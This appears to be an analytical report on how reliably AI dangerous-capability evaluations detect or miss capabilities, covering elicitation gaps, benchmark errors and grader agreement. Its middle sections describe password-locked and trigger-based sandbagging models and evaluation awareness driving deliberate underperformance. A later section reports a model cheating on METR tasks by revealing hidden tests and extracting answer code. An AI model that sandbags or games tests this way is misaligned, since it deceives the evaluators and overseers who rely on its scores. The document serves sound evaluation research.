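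An expert who adapts each prompt to the model's previous answer has run only one trial, even after a hundred prompts. Kaur points out that one such campaign can still be strong evidence. If the expert's method would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. Kaur's percentages are hypothetical. An evaluator would have to use reference models to measure the method's success rate against risky models, and its success rate against acceptable ones is even harder to establish.

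Failures on different tasks don't add up to a large sample for any one task either. Ten failures on each of 30 tasks make 300 in total, enough to put an upper bound of about 1% on the average success rate across the tasks. But the model might succeed at one of the tasks a quarter of the time.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator would need 5,841 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding. The right detection limit therefore depends on how many attempts the threat scenario allows.

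Long tasks complicate this because evaluators often divide them into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a test shows about an attacker's whole campaign. In its example, an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that a campaign has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim for campaigns of up to 169 attempts at individual milestones, or 185 with a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, they support it for only up to ten attempts.

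The difference matters for hacking, where an intruder who has stolen a password may be able to keep it after a later step fails. The result also assumes that an agent that reaches a milestone by itself is no more likely to pass it than one that starts from the prepared position. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the milestone test doesn't check this assumption, and they show how a hidden common cause could break the guarantee. If 10% of campaigns happen on a system where every attempt succeeds, and the rest on systems where every attempt fails, the average success rate at each of two milestones is 10%. An evaluator who assumed independence would expect agents to pass both milestones in 1% of campaigns, but they would pass both in 10%.

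### Trials with people

Testing whether a model helps novices requires a person for each trial and a comparison of two success rates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

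Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the AI group's true success rate being much lower than the internet group's or about two and a half times as high.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and they planned for a 90% chance of detecting that difference (90% power). The tasks proved much harder. At the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

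The researchers got a more precise estimate by combining results from five tasks, including two that measured basic laboratory skills. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But data on individual steps also suggest that AI helped, since more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. As with AISI's network range, partial progress was informative when complete successes were rare.

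*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers running such trials decide on the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, then recruit enough people to have at least 95% power to detect it. The reasoning is that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The paper gives a fivefold increase in performance as an example of a worrying effect.

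The number of people needed depends more on the size of the effect to be detected than on the chosen power. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a simple approximation for a one-sided test suggests that about 50 people in each group would give 95% power to detect a fivefold increase. Hong and colleagues recruited more than that. Detecting a doubling with the same power would take about 440 per group.

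Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence tests, because "no significant difference" often means only that a trial was too small. In an equivalence test, researchers state in advance the largest effect they would ignore, then test whether the data rule out a larger effect in either direction. For safety, ruling out a large increase matters most. The upper limit of 2.62 in the novice trial is well below five, so the data count against a fivefold increase, at least for those participants, tasks and models, but don't rule out a doubling.

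Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections for testing several effects at once can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report results with and without the corrections. This seems to conflict with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's advice because the two start from different assumptions. A stricter test makes a danger easier to miss in an ordinary uplift trial, which assumes that AI has no effect, but it makes a model harder to clear when the trial assumes, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do, that the capability is present.

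A power requirement wouldn't suit every study with human participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that power matters less in descriptive studies, which observe how people use AI and where they get stuck. Such a study can show, for instance, that novices ask the wrong questions, even if it doesn't estimate a success rate. It could inform a decision to add safeguards, but it couldn't support a claim that a model gives no meaningful help.

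### A floor written as a detection limit

A regulator could set the minimum number of independent attempts at each task so that a model with a 5% success rate would have at least a 95% chance of succeeding once or more. The evaluator would fix the number of attempts or the sequential stopping rule in advance, then report the number of attempts and successes, the upper limit on the success rate, and the tools and token budget for each attempt. The limit would apply only to the set-up tested, because weak prompts or tools could hide a capability however many attempts the evaluator made.

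This wording suits tasks that a model can't complete by luck, such as taking over a network. It would not work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will eventually answer correctly. For question sets like OpenAI's virology test, a minimum standard would have to specify how precise the average score must be.

On "The Last Ones", clearing a model under the 5% limit would require 59 failed attempts. At 100 million tokens each, that is 5.9 billion tokens, about six times what AISI allowed for Mythos Preview. A 1% limit would require 299 attempts and about 30 billion tokens. If tokens cost $5 per million on average, the attempts would cost about $30,000 under the 5% limit and $150,000 under the 1% limit. A large developer could afford either, but a small outside evaluator with dozens of tasks might not. If one success is enough to flag a model, the evaluator can stop at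 the first success. A model with a 30% success rate would reach it in between three and four attempts on average, so most of the cost would come from models that keep failing the task.

For a trial with people, the detection limit would be the smallest increase in success that the trial must be able to detect. With the design that Hong and colleagues used, detecting a doubling in success would take about 880 people and up to 137,000 hours in the laboratory, compared with up to about 24,000 hours in their trial. A regulator could reduce the number of people and hours needed by accepting a larger detectable effect, choosing tasks that more novices can finish, or measuring partial progress.

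## How can missed capabilities be counted?

To measure an evaluation's sensitivity, an examiner needs models that definitely have the capability, and ordinary testing identifies only some of them. A model that takes over a test network clearly has the capability, but one that fails may lack it, or the evaluator may have given it poor prompts, the wrong tools or too small a budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. The paper points out that nobody has a principled way to check that an evaluator has brought out a model's best performance.

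The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in an evaluator's tests and what it can do. Extra attempts won't close the gap if, for example, the test software deletes information the model needs.

How much of the gap matters depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart note that, for misuse, an evaluator has to find only the capabilities an attacker could bring out, which may be less than the model's full potential. They consider the gap more worrying for a model that acts by itself, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered.

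### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the gap can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and its scores reflect how many actions a model needs compared with people. The benchmark's publisher ran Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's tools and memory during a test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

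ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The gap was wider at lower "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
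| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A larger budget doesn't explain the difference. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

An elicitation gap causes a miss only when the capability threshold lies between the two scores. If the threshold were 50%, an evaluator using the standard harness would flag Astra at the three highest effort settings and clear it at the other three. If it were 90%, the evaluator would clear Astra at every setting. ARC Prize reasonably uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as the most that Astra can do.

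### Models with a locked skill

Researchers can create models of known capability by hiding a skill in them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password measures what the model can do. The researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password, as an evaluator would have to.

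Further training on correct examples worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Examples from a weaker model recovered less, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from whether each one is right, also often worked, but it did worse on tasks where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

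The method's need for correct examples is a problem for the most dangerous capabilities. If a model could find a kind of software flaw that no human knows about, nobody could write those examples. Both Greenblatt and colleagues and Barnett and Thiergart identify this limit.

Later results are less encouraging even where examples exist. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several elicitation methods on four locked models from an earlier study, *The Elicitation Game*. All four are versions of Mistral, an open model. Two have a password lock, and two have a lock based on "circuit breaking", which disrupts the model's internal processing. Each pair has a base model and an "instruct" version, which has had extra training in following instructions. The table gives each model's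 accuracy after elicitation. The last column applies a hypothetical capability threshold of 50%, assuming that all four models could exceed it when unlocked.

| Elicitation method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct | Models flagged at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% | 3 of 4 |
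| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% | 2 of 4 |
| Adding random noise to the model | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0 of 4 |
| Retraining the whole model on examples | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% | 1 of 4 |
| Niyigaba and colleagues' trained method | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% | 3 of 4 |

On these assumptions, sensitivity ranges from zero to 75% on the same four models, depending only on the elicitation method. The best method also differs from model to model. Five worked examples do well against the password locks but badly against circuit breaking. Retraining the whole model, which is close to what succeeded for Greenblatt and colleagues, works on only one of the four. Its results were also inconsistent, with accuracy on the password-locked base model varying by about 17 points either way over five runs.

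A sensible evaluator would try several methods and keep each model's best score, but that would still flag only three of the four models. Evaluators therefore have to report the whole elicitation procedure with any sensitivity figure, including the number of methods tried, because changing the procedure changes the test, even if the questions stay the same.

### Blind exercises

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but an outside evaluator would not, and might stop looking after a plausible low score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this situation with two teams. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, three of them harmless decoys and two that underperformed unless given a trigger. The other team had to work out which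 were which.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could study the models' answers and internal activity, but could not train them. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three decoys. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but withdrew their accusation against the one they had caught. They also cleared one decoy. Their sensitivity was therefore one in two in both phases, although their share of correct verdicts rose from one in five to two in five.

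One success in two is compatible with almost any detection rate, since the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%. In a practice round with five simpler models, the investigators again missed one of two sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate.

The exercise is more informative about why the investigators missed things. After it ended, the researchers found that training on one correct example of a task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The investigators were allowed to use this method, but in their 240 person-hours they didn't have time to try it on the only task where one of the two models underperformed.

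The investigators also had a harder task than most evaluators. They had to decide whether a model was sandbagging, and an increase in score after training was hard to interpret because training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. A capability evaluation only has to establish whether the model can reach the threshold. If training on one example raises the score past the threshold, the evaluator can flag the model without deciding why the first score was low. Another exercise could measure missed capability directly by asking each team for the highest score it can get and comparing that with the score when the trigger is present.

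### What later testers found

Evaluators can also look for missed capabilities by retesting an old model with newer methods. In a cybersecurity example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a benchmark's examples of a common memory flaw. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The extra attempts explain part of the rise from 71% to 100%, but none of the rise from 5% to 71%.

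In July 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products, so the official harness underestimated what paying customers could get from the model without special effort. OpenAI benefits from high scores on a puzzle benchmark, but a developer has much less reason to look for a better result on a test that could delay a release.

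A regulator could count missed capabilities by having a new team retest every cleared model a year later. Suppose the original evaluators correctly flagged seven models and cleared twenty, and the new team found that three of the twenty had the capability at release. Then at least ten models had the capability and the original evaluators caught seven, so the sensitivity of their evaluation was at most 70%. It could be lower, because the new team may also have missed some.

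The comparison works only if the model stays the same. AISI's higher success rate on "The Last Ones" with a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview doesn't show that AISI underestimated the earlier version. Developers would therefore have to keep old versions available to testers, along with a record of the original set-up. The count would also come too late for the models it covers, although it could still help a regulator decide how much to trust the evaluator's next clearance.

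### Several institutes, one model

Testing the same model in several places gives a faster answer. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams compared their code and traced the differences to how their software read the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

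The differences on a reading test were larger, and faulty code didn't cause them. Britain scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7 on a scale of 100. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its prompts. The margin of error was 0.3 points for the United States and 0.4 for Britain, so chance can't explain the gap of more than nine points between them. If 80 had been the threshold for a dangerous capability, only the United States would have flagged the model.

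Such results show that some capabilities were missed, but not how many, because there may be others that every team missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they can't catch every animal they want to count, and evaluators could borrow their method. Suppose one team gets a model to solve 20 tasks and another gets it to solve 18, with 15 in common. The second team found 15 of the first team's 20, or 75%. If its 18 tasks are also 75% of everything the model can solve, the total is 24. The two teams together found 23, so they probably missed one. This works only if the teams' failures are independent. Two teams that both tested Astra with the standard harness would agree closely, and the estimate would suggest that they had missed almost nothing.

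Shared software can cause the same problem. In a later exercise by the same network of institutes, teams from Britain, Australia and the European Union tested two models on common sets of hacking tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the network published the results in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the success rates. Because the teams used the same tasks, they could have agreed on a score that was too low.

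That exercise doesn't measure disagreement between institutes either. The teams first aligned their set-ups, then each varied different settings, such as the number of attempts and the token budget. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the purpose was to understand problems of method, and that the models' results were secondary. Measuring disagreement would require each institute to test the same model by its own usual procedure and submit a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

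The institutes have since tried to make their methods more alike. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members agreed evaluators should report what elicitation they carried out, but had not settled which kinds to prioritise when time and money are short. The network's first guidance for outside evaluators, completed in 2026, covers how to improve elicitation in stages and make results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common guidance should reduce avoidable differences such as Singapore's first mathematics score, but it will also make the teams' mistakes more alike, which weakens any estimate based on their disagreements.

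### From planted skills to natural ones

Of these approaches, only planting skills tells evaluators the correct answer before the test begins. An evaluator who finds 90% of planted skills may still find a much smaller share of natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock may be a simple rule inside the model, whereas a natural capability could stay hidden for more complicated reasons. They also trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the skill easier to elicit than a natural one.

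In one of their experiments, small models that learned a skill and its lock together from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned the skill first and the lock later. This suggests that the timing of the lock might matter, but the number of examples was still small, and these were toy models that applied simple functions to short strings of digits.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models learned to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal the plan, or harder to catch, because it could adapt to the evaluator's methods.

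A more basic problem is that locked models imitate only one cause of a low score, which is concealment. The gap in Astra's results arose because the standard harness discarded reasoning that the model could have used, not because the model hid anything. An evaluator might unlock every password-locked model on short questions and still choose a harness that lowers the score on a long task by 37 points. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models test whether a method finds skills that some prompt could reveal, but give little indication of what better tools would add. A fair set of reference models would therefore need to include long tasks on which the choice of tools and memory makes a large, known difference.

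Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could make the estimate wrong even if the reference models were otherwise good. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models behaved differently during evaluations. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts designed to increase this awareness also increased deliberate underperformance. A password-locked model responds to its password whether or not it recognises the test. Suppose an evaluation catches 90% of password-locked models, but one in five naturally capable models recognises the test and hides its skill. If the evaluation catches 90% of the rest, its real sensitivity is 72%, although the reference results would still show 90%.

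It is hard to tell from a low score whether a model has underperformed, because its actual capability may be unknown (*Propensities Please*, 2026). The paper asks a model data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that they test for dangerous capabilities and that high scorers will undergo treatment that damages their abilities. A lower score with the note shows that the model is willing to underperform when it believes the stakes are high, but not that it did so on any particular real test. Also, a model that suspects a test even without the note would score the same both times.

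Another method, which psychologists use to detect faked memory loss, is to look for scores below chance. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, and suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform. They tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, so the method would miss them. Larger models may behave differently, but a score near chance doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

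### Are there 29 reference models?

Under the aircraft inspectors' rule, demonstrating 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence takes at least 29 independent reference models, and far fewer have been published. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses five models with known sandbagging behaviour, including the two from the main round of AISI's exercise. Niyigaba and colleagues used four others. If an evaluation flagged all nine, and all nine were independent, it would demonstrate a sensitivity of only 72% with 95% confidence. With the first five alone, the figure would be 55%.

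The models are not all independent, either. AISI's two sandbagging models come from the same version of Llama, and Niyigaba and colleagues' four are all versions of Mistral. Training more locked copies is fairly cheap, but an elicitation method that works on one copy will probably work on the next. The correction that Kaur applies to similar prompts allows a rough estimate of the effect. If results on models from the same base have a correlation of 0.3, 29 of them provide about as much information as three independent models. The 0.3 is a guess, because there are too few models to estimate the correlation well.

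The models would also need the skill that the evaluation is meant to find. Models built around hacking exercises couldn't be used to set a floor for virology tests, so each field would need its own 29 models. They would have to be new to the evaluator. AISI published its models so that other researchers could study them, but this lets evaluators practise on them before an examination. An examiner would need a private supply of models and would have to replace them regularly, as the organisers of laboratory proficiency tests replace their samples.

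Models whose capabilities have not been artificially locked could fill part of the gap. Once any evaluator gets a model to complete a task, the model is known to have that capability. Mythos Preview has taken over AISI's simulated network, so an examiner could give the model and a similar network to another evaluator and see whether that team finds the ability too. However, this test would include only capabilities that somebody had already found, which are probably easier to find than the ones everyone has missed. It would therefore tend to overestimate an evaluator's sensitivity.

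Examiners cannot use the models now available to show with 95% confidence that an evaluation catches at least 90% of capable models, but they could still identify poor evaluations with a small set. Suppose an examiner had nine independent reference models and required an evaluation to flag at least eight. An evaluation that catches half of capable models would pass 2% of the time, and one that catches 90% would pass 77% of the time.

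## How often is an alarm false or the score wrong?

To measure how often an evaluation raises a false alarm, an examiner needs models known to lack the dangerous skill. Very weak models are easy to find, but an evaluation that clears them shows little about its accuracy. Models just below the capability threshold are more informative, but an examiner can rarely be sure that they lack the skill. Even the careful investigators in AISI's blind exercise, who were looking for sandbagging rather than a dangerous skill, mostly raised false alarms about the harmless decoys.

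A false alarm may lead a developer to hold back a useful model or add safeguards that block legitimate questions from biologists. After several false alarms, a true one is also easier to dismiss.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Many tests for dangerous capabilities are easier than causing the harm they are meant to predict. A model that can't answer questions about virology probably can't guide a novice through making a virus, so a failed test is fairly reassuring if the evaluators got the model to perform at its best. A pass is weaker evidence of danger, because the novice still needs equipment, materials and manual skill. Even if the model also passes a test on troubleshooting failed experiments, a sceptic can argue that a novice wouldn't know what to ask it.

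Developers tend to make their tests harder as models pass the old ones. Critics of this practice fear that a model will pass every available test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. They want developers and governments to agree in advance on a test so realistic that passing it would be enough to justify those measures. In one version, novices would receive money and a garage-style laboratory and try to produce a harmless virus from start to finish, including buying the materials. Half would have help from an AI model, and the other half would have only the internet.

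The trial by Hong and colleagues is fairly close to this design, but so few participants finished that its main result was inconclusive. A novice might fail a very hard test even with a dangerous model's help, so failure on such a test is weaker evidence that the model is safe, though success is stronger evidence that it is dangerous.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose an evaluation has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and one model in 20 has the capability it tests for. Of 1,000 models, 50 have the capability, and the evaluation flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that lack it. Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, or 32%. Of the 860 models it clears, 855 lack the capability, or 99.4%.

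The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A clearance divides the odds by 9. Starting odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19 after a flag and 1 to 171 after a clearance.

| Share of models with the capability | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right |
|---|---|---|
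| 1 in 20 | 32% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 5 | 69% | 97% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 in 5 | 97% | 69% |

People often misjudge how many alarms are false. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet even physicians mistake the test's sensitivity for that figure.

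The last column of the table matters most for AI, because the share of models with the capability is likely to rise as each generation gets closer to a threshold. For 99% of clearances to be correct when half of models have the capability, an evaluation with 90% specificity would need a sensitivity of 99.1%. Demonstrating that sensitivity with 95% confidence would take about 330 independent reference models that have the capability, and the evaluation would have to flag all of them.

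*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that clinicians need predictive values, and that researchers report sensitivity and specificity partly because they are easier to measure. The same applies to release decisions, but predictive values depend on the share of capable models among those not yet tested, which nobody can count. A developer could still report how often its verdicts would be right under several stated assumptions about that share.

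When the capability is rare, the best way to make flags more reliable is to improve specificity. In the one-in-20 case, raising specificity to 99% makes 83% of flags correct, while raising sensitivity to 100% makes only 34% correct. A second test can also make flags more reliable. If two tests each have 90% sensitivity and specificity and make independent errors, a model flagged by both has the capability 81% of the time. But requiring both flags cuts sensitivity to 81%, and two sets of written questions would probably make many of the same errors.

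An evaluator could also combine an easy test with a hard one. Suppose 100 of 2,000 models have the capability. The easy test flags 98 of them, along with half of the other 1,900. It clears the remaining 952 models, and 99.8% of those clearances are right. The evaluator then runs the hard test on the flagged models. It flags half of those with the capability and 2% of the rest, and its errors are independent of the easy test's. This gives 68 flags, of which 72% are right. The other 980 models were flagged by the easy test but not by the hard one. Of these, 49 have the capability, which is 5%, the same share as in the original 2,000. Even with a harder test, evaluators therefore still need a rule for models with mixed results.

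### Errors in the questions and the marking

Marking errors reduce both a test's sensitivity and its specificity. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

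The errors mostly lowered scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that models' scores rose after the corrections and their rankings stayed broadly similar. Stable rankings help someone comparing models' mathematical ability, but not a developer with a fixed capability threshold, because a model whose score is too low can miss the threshold even if its rivals' scores are too low as well. FrontierMath doesn't test for a dangerous capability, but its errors suggest a risk in making tests harder, since fewer people can check the answers to harder questions.

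Other faults raise scores, and one test can have both kinds. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects, in which a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers checked each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, since models usually solved them.

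In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Both faults make a capable model look weaker. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory, which makes a model look stronger. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning used remembered release notes for the software to work out the name of a setting the tests required. An evaluator can't assume the two effects cancel out, because both depend on the model and its training data.

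OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Both groups looked only at 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could have missed other broken tasks.

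Overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions again lowered scores. Some hidden tests raised scores by checking too little and passing incomplete solutions. Engineers considered such lax tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the share that were sound. Even if they solved every sound task, at least 8 percentage points of their score came from broken tasks by the agents' count, or 14 by the engineers'.

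*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular tests of AI agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. In a test for a dangerous capability, a fault like this would cause false alarms, while overly strict marking would lead evaluators to miss capabilities. Changing the threshold can't correct for faults that affect some models more than others.

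### One model with three time horizons

Even a test with sound questions can give very different results if a model cheats. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In some attempts, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

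| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives too high a figure if it couldn't. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several informative long tasks, and the upper end of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 50 hours, the model would fall below it if cheating attempts counted as failures and above it if they counted as successes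 or were discarded.

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. METR's own test did little to change the odds, so its judgement rested mainly on what it already had reason to believe. That is reasonable for one model, but it would be a poor way to notice the first model that breaks from the trend.

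A performance floor could require evaluators to decide how they will count cheating before they see any results, and to report the score under each counting method. This would stop anyone from choosing the most convenient score, though it wouldn't show which score is right. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions influences how often a model cheats, so evaluators would have to settle that wording in advance too.

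### How closely graders agree

A program can check whether code runs, but a grader has to judge a laboratory protocol or a reply to a person in crisis, and that grader is often another AI model. If two graders would mark the same answer differently, the result depends partly on which one marked it.

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement. Suppose two graders each mark 10 of 100 answers as dangerous and agree on only two of them. They also agree that 82 answers are safe, so their overall agreement is 84%. If each had chosen ten answers at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two graders, corrects for this:

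κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here it is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. To reach 0.80, the graders would have to agree on at least nine of the ten dangerous answers. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders and can allow for missing marks. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, it can treat a gap of four points as worse than a gap of one. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that graders disagree more than expected by chance.

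Caban proposes three minimums for alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and other risks, and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment or legal compliance. The lowest comes from Krippendorff's guidance, which also requires 0.80 for firm conclusions. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes similar minimums for certifying healthcare robots, with kappa of at least 0.80 for safety-critical judgements and 0.70 for others. It uses alpha when there are three or more graders, and requires at least three for safety-critical judgements. It is stricter than Caban's proposal because the lower end of the 95% interval must reach the minimum, so a high value from a few examples isn't enough.

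The numbers are conventions, and neither proposal shows that 0.80 separates graders who make good release decisions from those who don't. Kappa can also be low when danger is rare, even if graders agree on almost every run. If two graders each flag one run in 100, and flag different runs, they agree on 98% of runs, but kappa is slightly below zero. Eide and Holt therefore require evaluators to publish the full table of marks whenever this might be a problem.

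Many evaluators don't report such a statistic. Caban found none in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, although Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failures and five of them involved no grading. Caban then had three AI models classify the same papers independently. Caban and the models agreed well on which statistic each paper used, with an alpha of 0.834, but less well on whether the statistic suited the study's design, where alpha was 0.536, below Caban's own minimum for exploratory work.

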